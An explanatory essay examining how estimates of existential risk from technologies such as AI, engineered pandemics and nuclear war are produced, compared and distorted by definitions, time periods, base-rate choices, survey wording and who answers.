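# Can Estimates of Existential Risk from Future Technology Be More Than Guesswork?

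## What is being estimated, and why can the past not settle it?

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends the human species or permanently and drastically reduces its prospects. Philosophers, physicists, biologists and risk analysts have published estimates of how probable such an event is, usually for the coming century and often for a single cause, such as nuclear war, an engineered pandemic, or an artificial intelligence (AI) that escapes human control. The estimates matter because governments and charities must decide how to divide limited money. But nobody has observed such an event, so there is no record from which to calculate its frequency. The estimates therefore rest heavily on personal judgement, and they differ by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

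That distance arises partly because people really disagree about the world and partly because they estimate different things under the same name. The second cause is easier to clear up.

### Existential and global catastrophe

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as the risk of any outcome that would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Much later work still uses this definition.

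Extinction is too narrow a definition of existential catastrophe. Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives examples of other outcomes that seem about as bad. A war or a pandemic might reduce humanity to a small population at subsistence level, with advanced civilisation never returning. A dictatorship might use new technology to take permanent control of the world. Extreme climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support. The definition is also too broad in one respect, because humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, and only premature extinction counts as a catastrophe.

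The wider definition makes estimates harder to check. Greaves points out that people living just after a worldwide takeover could not be certain whether it would last, so even they might be unable to tell whether an existential catastrophe had happened.

A global catastrophe is a disaster that passes a stated threshold of harm. The threshold is a minimum set short of extinction, so a disaster that killed everyone would also count. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) note in *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, that the related term "global catastrophic risk" has no single crisp definition. A footnote in another version of the review lists two thresholds in use: 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and the death of a tenth of the world's population. With about eight billion people alive, a tenth is 800 million, or eighty times the lower death toll. COVID-19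 had killed about 12.7 million people by January 2022, according to one estimate cited by Baum (2022) in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, so it passes the lower threshold but falls far short of the higher one. The 1918 influenza killed between 1 and 5% of humanity, which is also less than a tenth. A forecaster who uses the lower threshold therefore has recent cases to count. A common version of the higher threshold is the death of a tenth of humanity within five years, and a forecaster who uses it has to reason about a death toll that neither pandemic came close to.

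### Severity, period and response

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, collected 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard. Baum wrote a reply the same year. His summary of it for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, where he works, first discusses how severe an event must be to count as an existential catastrophe. Beard and colleagues set the minimum at the collapse of civilisation, while other researchers set it at extinction. Wherever the minimum is set, the probability being estimated is that some event will exceed it, so an estimator has to study both how likely the event is and how likely it is to be that severe.

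Suppose, to use invented numbers, that two analysts both put the chance of a nuclear war this century at 10%, and agree that one such war in three would bring down civilisation and one in 500 would kill everyone. One analyst reports the risk of collapse, which is 3.3%, and the other reports the risk of extinction, which is 0.02%. A newspaper could print either figure as "the existential risk from nuclear war", and readers would think the analysts disagreed more than a hundredfold, even though they agree on all the underlying probabilities. Beard and colleagues warn that some sources in their collection do not consider severity at all.

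In their reply to Baum, *Existential Risk Assessment*, the same three reviewers add that a term like "existential catastrophe" can carry a value judgement. How much loss counts as drastic depends partly on what is worth having.

A probability also has to be tied to a period. A steady risk of 1 in 10,000 a year comes to about 1% over a century and nearly 10% over a thousand years. The review includes two estimates from the "doomsday argument", which is statistical reasoning about where in human history a person should expect to find himself. One author put the chance that humanity fails to last another 5,100 years at less than 2.5%, and another put the chance for the next century alone at 20%. Spread evenly over 5,100 years, 2.5% is about 0.05% a century, so the two estimates differ by a factor of about 400, rather than the eight suggested by comparing 20% with 2.5%.

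The risk also depends on what people do about it. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, distinguish three layers of defence: preventing a catastrophe from starting, responding before it becomes global, and being resilient enough that some people survive. Anyone who estimates the chance of extinction has assumed something about each layer, whether or not they wrote it down. Beard and colleagues generally read the published numbers as "business as usual" estimates, in which people keep working against a risk about as hard as they did when the estimate was made. They suspect that this overstates future risk because it leaves out new policies and protective technology, though they allow that economic development can also make global systems more fragile. Publishing an estimate can also change the risk. If governments respond to an alarming estimate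 by signing a treaty that works, the decades without a catastrophe that follow do not show that the estimate was wrong.

### Frequency and degree of belief

Even with severity, period and response fixed, "probability" can mean two things. One is a frequency, which is how often something happens in a long run of similar cases. The other is a degree of belief, or subjective probability, which is a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly a person expects an event, given what they know.

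Bostrom illustrates the difference with the first atomic bomb. Some people worried at the time that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, so in that sense there was never any danger. But Bostrom argues that the risk was real for people who did not yet know this, because they had to decide using the knowledge they had. He therefore defines the probability of a disaster as the best current subjective estimate of it, and adds that most of the serious existential risks have no precedent. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he again acknowledges that such estimates inevitably rely on subjective judgement.

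Even a subjective probability has to meet some standards. On the Bayesian account, a person starts with a prior, a probability held before looking at the evidence, and revises it by a fixed rule (Bayes' theorem) as evidence comes in. Beard and colleagues stress that this person must also explain their reasons so that others can challenge them. In most sciences, enough evidence accumulates that the choice of prior eventually hardly matters, but evidence about existential risk is sparse, so the prior keeps much of its influence.

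Analysts usually anchor a prior by looking for past cases. A reference class is the set of past cases with which someone compares a new one, and the base rate is how often the event occurred within that set. This works tolerably well for some natural hazards, though even there estimates can differ widely. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall list two published estimates for volcanic eruptions of a thousand cubic kilometres, one that they recur every 1.1 million years and another that they recur every 17,000. Nuclear war poses a deeper difficulty, because no observation settles which reference class is right. An analyst might count years since 1945, crises between nuclear powers, or wars between great powers in any century, and each class has its own base rate.

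### The survival record

Humanity has one long record to draw on, which is its own survival. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses that record to put an upper limit on the risk from natural causes, including causes nobody has thought of.

They start by assuming a constant annual rate of extinction, μ, so the probability of surviving for t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, and they ask which rates would make surviving that long implausible. A species would have about a one in ten chance of surviving 200,000 years if the risk were 1 in 87,000 a year, and about a one in a million chance if it were 1 in 14,000. They conclude that the natural risk is probably below 1 in 87,000 a year and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000, or about 0.1% and 0.7% per century. Counting instead from the origin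 of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers these limits to 1 in 870,000 and 1 in 140,000 a year.

These are upper limits, so the true rate could be far lower, and the calculation does not show how much lower. Some outside evidence is consistent with them. Fossil estimates of how often mammal species die out are below the upper limit, and *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years.

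One objection is that only a species that has survived can make this calculation. If scientific observers take a very long time to appear, any species able to make it will have a long record of survival, however dangerous its past. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested four models of how observers might arise. In the simplest, one decisive step, such as language, has the same small chance of happening each year. The ceilings on extinction risk then rise by less than a factor of two, however small that chance is. This is because a lineage that produces observers despite a high risk of extinction will usually have done so quickly, so its record would be short. The distortion becomes severe only if observers almost never appear early, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find implausible.

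The more important assumption is that the risk has stayed constant or fallen. Baum (2022) thinks this fails for many natural hazards, because the people exposed to them have changed. A large solar storm would have done our ancestors practically no harm, but today it could damage power networks and satellites. A pathogen that once killed off an isolated band, leaving no archaeological trace, could now spread by air travel. He also notes that civilisation in any form is only about 10,000 years old, so most of the record has no bearing on whether it might collapse. This seems right, and it limits the ceiling to extinction by hazards that affect modern people much as they affected foragers.

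Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say explicitly that there is no such ceiling for new technology. Applied to the 81 years since 1945, their calculation excludes only annual risks above about 1 in 35 at the looser standard and 1 in 6 at the stricter one. An annual risk of 1 in 35 would mean a 94% chance of extinction within a century, so these limits exclude almost nothing that anyone believes.

A short record without the event is likely under very different levels of risk. Eighty-one years would pass without it about 72% of the time if the annual risk were 0.4%, and almost always if the risk were one in a million. The record therefore favours the lower figure by a factor of only about 1.4, although the two risks differ by a factor of 4,000.

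Near misses add some information. Beard and colleagues cite Gordon Woo, who argues that analysts should count events that almost happened, such as asteroids that pass close to the Earth. Deciding how near a miss must be to count is another judgement. The most famous near miss of the nuclear age, the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, also calls for judgement. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the crisis at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suppose that one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction through nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks the sunlight and crops fail. Multiplying the lower of Kennedy's odds by that fraction gives an extinction risk of about 1 in 3,000 for the year, more than four times their most cautious ceiling on natural risk. This is a fair argument that human-made risks may exceed natural ones, but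 it relies on a president's impression and a supposed extinction rate.

### What the start date does

A formula from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace seems to solve this problem, since it turns any run of years without an event into a probability. Laplace devised it for cases where someone knows only how often the event has happened so far. It starts by assuming that every annual probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After n years without the event, the chance of it in the next year is then 1/(n+2).

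To get from one year to many, work with the chance of escape. For the next year it is (n+1)/(n+2). For the year after, given one more year without the event, it is (n+2)/(n+3). Multiply these fractions together for m years and nearly everything cancels, leaving (n+1)/(n+m+1). The chance that the event happens at least once in the next m years is whatever remains:

m / (n + m + 1)

If the event is human extinction and m is 100 years, the result depends on the start date. If we count from 1945, when the first nuclear weapon existed, n is 81 and the formula gives 100/182, or about 55%. From the beginning of the species, n is 200,000 and it gives 100/200,101, or about 0.05%. From the beginning of civilisation, 10,000 years ago, it gives about 1%. All three calculations use the same rule and the same fact, that extinction has not happened, so the choice of start date alone can change the answer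 by a factor of 1,100.

Counting from 1945 is reasonable if nuclear weapons made everything before them irrelevant, and counting from 200,000 years ago is reasonable if they changed little. But how much they changed is the question in dispute, and the record of survival cannot settle it.

The 55% isn't reliable either, because it depends on an unreasonable starting assumption. When n is zero, the formula gives even odds of extinction in the first year. That assumption has little effect on the estimate after 200,000 years of survival, but it still has a considerable effect after 81. The problem is worse for a technology that nobody has built yet, because n is zero and the formula puts the chance of disaster in its first century at 100/101, or 99%.

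A different formula lowers the estimate, but the result still depends heavily on the start date. Baum (2022) uses 1/(3n) for the annual probability of a failure that has not happened in n years. This gives about 2 in a million with 200,000 years, and about 4 in a thousand with the 77 years from 1945 to when he wrote. Over a century, the larger figure amounts to a probability of about 35%, compared with 56% under Laplace's rule for the same 77 years. Changing the formula therefore changes the century estimate by less than a factor of two, while changing the start date changes it by a factor of more than a thousand.

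### How researchers have produced their numbers

Beard and colleagues sort the methods that researchers use, or could use, into four families. Analytical arguments, such as the doomsday argument, start from general considerations and need no evidence about any particular hazard. Modelling includes simple extrapolation from past events, diagrams of how a system could fail, and large scientific models built for other purposes. Subjective approaches use one person's opinion or the average of many. Structured approaches also start from opinion, but they give more weight to people with a good record, have experts exchange reasons and revise their answers, or let participants trade on the outcome in a market.

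The three reviewers graded ten methods from very low to high on four criteria. Rigour is how well a method uses the limited evidence. Uncertainty is how well it handles and reports what nobody knows. Accessibility is how easily a small research group can apply it, and utility is how much its results help decision-makers.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
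| Analytical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large-scale models | High | High | Very low | High |
| Individual opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
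| Weighted aggregation | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Enhanced solicitation (structured questioning of experts) | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

The grades are informal and reflect the reviewers' own judgement. Still, they show a clear pattern, which Baum pointed out in his reply: the methods that give better results are harder to use. The best grades go to adapted large-scale models, which exist for pandemics, climate and asteroids, but there is no such model to adapt for a machine that nobody has built. Bayesian networks, which map how each part of a system affects the others, also do well, but the reviewers knew of no one who had applied them directly to existential risk. As Bostrom noticed in 2002, prediction markets have the problem that nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out.

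Of the 66 sources that Beard and colleagues counted, 45% relied at least partly on the opinion of the author or of others, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. These included every source on AI. One of the AI studies used a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that could lead to disaster, but some of the inputs to the tree still had to come from opinion. The count covers the literature up to about 2019, and it does not show that the AI estimates were worse than the rest.

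The other 55% are not necessarily reliable either. In two of the studies in the review, Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby (2014) and Ron Fouchier (2015) estimated the risk of a pandemic from laboratory experiments on influenza viruses. They used the same model, multiplying the chance that a worker catches the virus in the laboratory by the chance that containment then fails. Their results differ by more than seven orders of magnitude because they interpreted the historical data differently.

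Baum also asks, in the same reply, when anyone needs a numerical estimate of a risk. An action that reduces a risk and has no downside is worth taking whatever the size of the risk, and decision-makers often learn more from the analysis than from the final figure. Both points are true, but they offer little help to someone who has to choose between two costly programmes.

### What would make a judgement disciplined

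If judgement is unavoidable, we need a way to tell careful judgements from careless ones without waiting for the catastrophe. Five tests can serve as a working definition of disciplined judgement. Passing them all doesn't guarantee that an estimate is right, but a forecaster who fails them has given others little reason to accept the estimate.

1. The forecaster states reasons, in enough detail that a critic can attack a particular step. Beard and colleagues describe interviews in which David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural disease that kills a billion people. The specialists tended to reject the idea outright. Manheim asked what fundamental reason made it impossible and had them think through what properties such a disease would need. Afterwards only one still called it impossible, and that expert now had a reason to give: public health measures would always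 be sufficient to stop it. Others can examine a claim like that.

2. The numbers are coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability. The chance of extinction from AI by 2100 cannot exceed the chance of extinction from all causes by 2100. Groups can fail here even when every member passes. Suppose three people put the chance of superintelligent AI at 10%, 50% and 90%, and the chance that it would then cause extinction at 90%, 10% and 50%. Multiplying the two medians gives 25%. Yet the three people's own combined answers are 9%, 5% and 45%, with a median of 9%.

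3. The answer stays the same when the question changes only in wording. Someone who gives a 2% chance that humanity dies out by 2100 should give a 98% chance that it does not. If the second answer comes back as 90%, neither figure deserves much weight.

4. The judgement responds to evidence, in the right direction and by a reasonable amount. Asking the same person twice is not enough to check this. In a study of future sea-level rise that Beard and colleagues discuss, the researchers put the same questions to experts two years apart. An expert whose answer moved might have been guessing both times, or might have learned something in between. It helps if forecasters say beforehand what would change their minds.

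5. The forecaster does well on related questions that resolve, such as whether an AI system will reach some milestone by next year. Here one can measure calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen: of the things a forecaster calls 10% likely, about one in ten should occur. Beard and colleagues caution that there is no obvious way to find out how far success on short-term questions carries over to long-term ones.

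## How far apart are the published estimates?

Published estimates of the risk from all causes combined over roughly a century range from about 1% to about 50%. Estimates for single hazards differ much more. Aird (2020) collected many of the older figures in a public database, noting the outcome and period each one covers. The database includes estimates from the philosopher John Leslie, the astronomer Martin Rees, an informal survey at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks, and the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimated the risk from each of the main hazards separately in his book *The Precipice* (2020).

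Most newer figures come from surveys. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) questioned both subject experts and people with good forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives its main results. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In February 2026, people who lead work on AI safety and existential risk answered a survey before the Summit on Existential Security, and 59 of them let the organisers publish their answers.

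The table lists these estimates by date. Those marked with a dagger are now out of date on AI, because they were made before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

| Who and when | Outcome | Period | Estimate | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie, 1996 † | Extinction | Next 500 years | 30% or more | Own judgement |
| Bostrom, 2002 † | Existential disaster | None given | Probably 25% or more | Own judgement |
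| Rees, 2003 † | Present civilisation does not survive | To 2100 | 50% or more | Own judgement |
| Oxford conference, 2008 † | Extinction | To 2100 | Median 19% | Informal survey |
| AI Impacts, 2016 † | Extremely bad long-run outcome of AI, such as extinction | None given | Median 5% | Survey of AI researchers |
| Ord, 2020 † | Existential catastrophe | To 2120 | About 1 in 6 | Own judgement, hazard by hazard |
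| AI Impacts, 2022 † | Extinction or a similarly bad outcome from AI | None given | Medians of 5%, 5% and 10% for three questions | Survey of AI researchers |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 † | Extinction | To 2100 | Median 1% | Tournament with discussion |
| XPT experts, 2022 † | Extinction | To 2100 | Median 6% | Tournament with discussion |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | None given | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Survey of AI researchers |
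| AI Impacts, December 2024 (published September 2026) | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | None given | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | Survey of AI researchers |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | To 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% | Survey of summit attendees |

Where the table gives both a mean and a median, the mean is higher, because a minority of respondents give very high answers. In the 2023 survey, the mean is three times the median, so newspapers can report very different figures from the same survey depending on which one they quote.

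### Putting the estimates on one scale

Some of the distance disappears once the periods match. If a risk is the same every year, a probability P over n years corresponds to an annual probability of

1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

Ord's 1 in 6 over a century comes to about 0.18% a year, and the Oxford median of 19% over 92 years comes to about 0.23%. Leslie's 30% is the highest total of the three, but it covers five centuries, so its annual rate is the lowest, at about 0.07%, or about 7% a century.

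The conversion assumes that the risk stays constant, and some of these estimators clearly do not expect it to. Ord also puts the chance that humanity avoids every existential catastrophe and eventually fulfils its potential at about one in two. If the risk stayed at 1 in 6 per century, the chance of avoiding catastrophe would drop below one in two within four centuries, so he must expect the risk to fall after this century.

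Estimates for short periods are even harder to convert reliably. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. The formula converts 10% in ten years to 65% in a hundred, which he did not claim. He may well think the danger is concentrated in the years when companies first build such systems. News reports can also misstate the period. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Hubinger's estimate correctly in the article, but the summary at the top gives the period as "this decade", which ends several years sooner.

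Other rows don't fit on a common scale. Rees estimated the chance of our present civilisation ending, which people might survive. The AI Impacts figures in the table cover only AI and have no deadline, so they can't be converted to an annual rate. The summit survey covers every cause and includes disempowerment, a loss of control over the future that might leave people alive. One attendee put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

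Lists of famous people's estimates also mix different quantities. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives figures for AI ranging from 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy to less than 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, and warns that people mean different things by "doom". It lists the alignment researcher Paul Christiano at 46%. Aird's database has him at about 10% in 2019, but that figure is for how much a failure to align AI, narrowly understood, lowers the expected value of the future. Christiano said at the time that he had made the 10% up and would give different numbers if asked again.

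People quoting an estimate can drop its conditions as easily as its definitions. In a note to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) lists Hubinger's figure with two others from the same autumn. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50% without specifying a time period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Without that condition, the 70% would look like Williams's forecast of what will happen.

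### The same question put to two groups

Measuring how much people disagree about the world requires asking them all the same question at about the same time. The XPT did this with 169 participants from June to October 2022. A little over half were superforecasters, whom the organisers chose for their accuracy on short-range questions. The others were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general.

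Participants made forecasts and wrote down their reasons. They then discussed the questions in mixed teams of experts and superforecasters, mostly through written comments, and could revise their numbers. They could earn bonuses for giving persuasive reasons and for correctly predicting what other participants would say. The institute wanted to test whether skill at predicting others' answers is an early sign of reliability, since nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100.

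| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters (median) | Experts (median) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death of a tenth of humanity, all causes | 9% | 20% | 2.2 |
| Extinction, all causes | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |

For single hazards, the experts are those who specialise in the hazard. The institute reports that the two groups' estimates, in percentage points, were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. As a ratio, their estimates differed almost as much for extinction from nuclear war as for extinction from AI. Percentage points are better for judging how much harm to expect, while the ratio better shows how differently the two groups think about a hazard. The ratio suggests that AI is less of a special case than the institute's headline finding implies.

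The relative gap on AI also shrinks for later dates. For extinction by 2030, the AI experts' median was 0.02%, 200 times the superforecasters' 0.0001%. The ratio is about 37 for extinction by 2050 and about eight for extinction by 2100.

The groups' estimates are much closer for smaller disasters. In a May and June 2026 survey reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. The two surveys were four years apart, so the comparison is loose. Still, it suggests that superforecasters give low figures for extinction because they doubt a disaster would go on to kill everyone, rather than because they think AI is safe.

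Estimates differ more within each group than the medians differ between groups. On extinction from AI by 2100, the highest of 88 superforecasters' answers was about 100 billion times the lowest answer above zero. Apart from two outliers, the 29 AI experts were closer together, with answers between about one in a thousand and near certainty. Their answers on extinction by 2030, however, differed by a factor of about 10 billion. For 2100, the 15 general experts on existential risk agreed most closely, but even their answers differed by a factor of 10 to 100.

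The figure of 11 orders of magnitude is accurate but easy to misread, because it depends on a few extreme answers. Among the experts and superforecasters combined, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of answers run from about one in a million to 37%, which is still between five and six orders of magnitude. But much of this range lies among people who think the risk is negligible. A forecaster who answers one in a million and another who answers one in a billion would probably give governments the same advice. The difference between 0.4% and 30% is less than two orders of magnitude, but it matters far more for deciding what to do.

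Four months of discussion hardly moved either side. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, also found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were. More generally, the participants who best predicted other people's answers tended to give lower risk estimates themselves. This is only a mild reason to trust the lower estimates, because we don't know whether people who are better at predicting their colleagues' answers are also better at predicting the distant future.

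### What AI researchers answer

AI Impacts has questioned far more people, though without discussion. For its 2023 survey it wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading venues, and Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the answers of the 2,778 who took part. Grace, in *FAQ*, a later defence of the survey's methods, describes two kinds of question about extinction. One asks about the long-run effects of advanced AI, and gives extinction as an example of an "extremely bad" outcome. The other comes in three wordings, and each respondent gets one of them at random. They ask for the probability that:

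- future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species";
- human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes such an outcome;
- future AI advances cause such an outcome within the next 100 years.

The second and third events are special cases of the first, so neither can be more likely. Yet in 2023 the median estimate was 5% for the first wording and 10% for one of the narrower ones, so the respondents' estimates are incoherent as a group. Grace concludes that the typical researcher puts the risk at 5% or more. That seems fair, as long as nobody relies on the difference between 5% and 10%. She also says it's unclear how much of the probability respondents assign to literal extinction, and sees some signs that the share is low.

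AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026. It sent 19,874 invitations, and one recipient in ten replied. After it removed people invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained. The median for the general wording rose from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. These details come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report by the Hungarian business site Portfolio.

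A small change in opinion can double a median when many people answer in round numbers. In the journal version of the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that 38% to 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. In the 2024 round, the share was 51% across the three wordings. Once that share passes one half, the median reaches 10%, even if most people have barely changed their minds.

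The researchers also disagree widely among themselves. In the 2024 round, a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less, and a quarter gave 25% or more. But roughly three in four put the chance at 1% or higher, so most agree that the risk is not negligible. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, goes a little too far in taking the spread to show that the field cannot agree on anything.

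The newest survey of researchers does not give probabilities. Cybernews questioned 103 of them in early October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), about 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 8% found it not at all plausible. A person can find something very plausible and still think it unlikely, and a "major risk" need not be existential, so the result cannot go in the table with the others.

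### Who answers

Survey results depend on who takes part, and people who have thought hard about extinction are often already worried about it. The median of 25% from the 59 summit attendees describes the opinion of people who mostly chose to work on these risks, as the organisers acknowledge. Someone who thought the danger was one in a million would have had little reason to take up such work.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on the subject, using a question adapted from AI Impacts' general wording. The median answer before the event was in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Self-selection probably explains much of the difference, but the Harvard question was also worded slightly differently and offered bands instead of a free answer, and AI had advanced for more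 than two years between the surveys.

The XPT had this problem too. About 42% of its experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats existential risk as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts were also more likely to drop out (51%, compared with 19% of the superforecasters). We can't tell from these figures how far the experts' medians would move with a more typical group, but they are reasons not to treat the expert median as the opinion of all experts.

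AI Impacts did more than most to avoid over-representing people already worried about AI. Its invitation did not mention risk, and it paid people to take part. Only about 10% of respondents in 2023 said they had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought little or very little about the subject gave a median estimate of 5%, the same as everyone else. This is good evidence that committed worriers did not produce the result, but the 85% who never replied might have answered differently. In the 2024 round, researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because these companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its sample.

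Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises how the survey frames its questions about extinction, and cites the concern that speculative scenarios distract from present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Grace points out that half the respondents had to consider everyday risks, including misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. She agrees that the answers are rough estimates and often inconsistent.

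SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews that Palisade Research, a nonprofit, recorded with current and former employees of AI companies. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more. The interviewees are not a random sample, because Palisade found them through personal contacts, and it acknowledges that members of safety teams are over-represented.

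Sceptics are harder to count because many decline to give a number. When the philosopher David Thorstad gave one in 2021, he put the risk from AI by 2070 at 0.00002%, or one in five million. His estimate startled some of his readers, but at least a tenth of the XPT superforecasters gave a lower figure for extinction from AI by 2100.

Close agreement may also come from copying. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to the general AI Impacts question. The median was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than among human experts. The models were probably trained on some of the same texts, including reports of earlier surveys, so their answers are much weaker evidence than 241 independent judgements would be.

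### Comparing hazards

Ord's estimates are the most complete set by a single author. He puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2120 at about 1 in 10 for unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human values. He gives 1 in 30 each for engineered pandemics and unforeseen dangers, and 1 in 50 for other human-made risks combined, such as nanotechnology and lasting dictatorship. His estimates are 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, 1 in 10,000 each for natural pandemics and supervolcanic eruptions, and 1 in a million for asteroids and comets.

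These numbers fit his total. If we assume the hazards are independent and multiply the chances of escaping each one, the combined risk is just under 18%, close to 1 in 6. AI contributes more than half of it. Unforeseen dangers contribute as much as engineered pandemics, and it is hard to say what evidence could support the estimate for unforeseen dangers.

Ord warns readers not to take his numbers as objective or precise. He intends them to show the right order of magnitude, and says each could easily be three times higher or lower, which for AI means about 3% to 30%. Aird, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, thinks even this is too confident, since a person might still be unsure of the order of magnitude after years of study. He also finds it unclear whether "unaligned AI" covers only systems that seize power for themselves or also systems that faithfully serve a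 tyrant. Aird's doubt about precision seems justified, because other careful people's estimates differ widely. Around the same time, Ord's fellow philosopher William MacAskill put existential risk for the 21st century at 1%, a small fraction of Ord's total.

Estimates for asteroid impacts, the best-measured hazard, are close. In 2015 Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong put the chance that an asteroid ends human life or permanently destroys civilisation within a century at 0.00013%, and Ord's figure for asteroids and comets is 0.0001%. For supervolcanoes, whose frequency is disputed, Pamlin and Armstrong's figure is 0.00003% and Ord's is 0.01%, more than 300 times higher.

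Estimates for human-made hazards also vary. One of the widest gaps is for engineered pandemics, where Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 is more than 16,000 times the 0.0002% that James Fodor gave in a critical review of Ord's book. Fodor was estimating extinction only, which explains part of the difference, and he asked readers not to take his figures very seriously. Their estimates for AI differ by a factor of 200, although Fodor considered only one way AI might cause a catastrophe.

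The ranking of hazards is somewhat steadier than the numbers:

| Source | AI | Engineered pandemic | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference, 2008 (extinction by 2100) | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| Ord, 2020 (existential catastrophe by 2120) | 10% | 3% | 0.1% |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 (extinction by 2100) | 0.38% | 0.01% | 0.074% |

All three rank AI as the greatest risk, though at the Oxford conference molecular nanotechnology weapons tied with it at 5%. They disagree about second place. Ord rates an engineered pandemic as more than thirty times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters rate nuclear war as about seven times as dangerous as an engineered pandemic.

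Whether AI ranks first also depends on the period and on who answers. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by 2030 was ten times as high for nuclear war as for AI. When the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked members of the public in 2023 to pick the most likely cause of human extinction, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI.

In the XPT, participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for biological risks and nuclear war. So part of the disagreement is about how fragile humanity is in general. A person's view on that raises or lowers all their estimates together, which helps to explain why rankings can stay much the same even when the numbers change.

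However, agreement on the order is weaker evidence than it looks. Aird cautions that many of the people in his database had probably seen one another's estimates or talked at length. Ord wrote twelve years after the Oxford survey, in the same city and on the same subject, so the survey's ranking may have influenced his.

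## How much does the answer depend on how people are asked?

Alongside the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates, most of them from Britain and the United States. When they answered in percentages, their median estimate was 5% for human extinction by 2100, close to the experts' 6%, and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample ten examples of known chances, such as 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning, and 1 in 10 million for a newborn baby becoming president of the United States. It then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median was now 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

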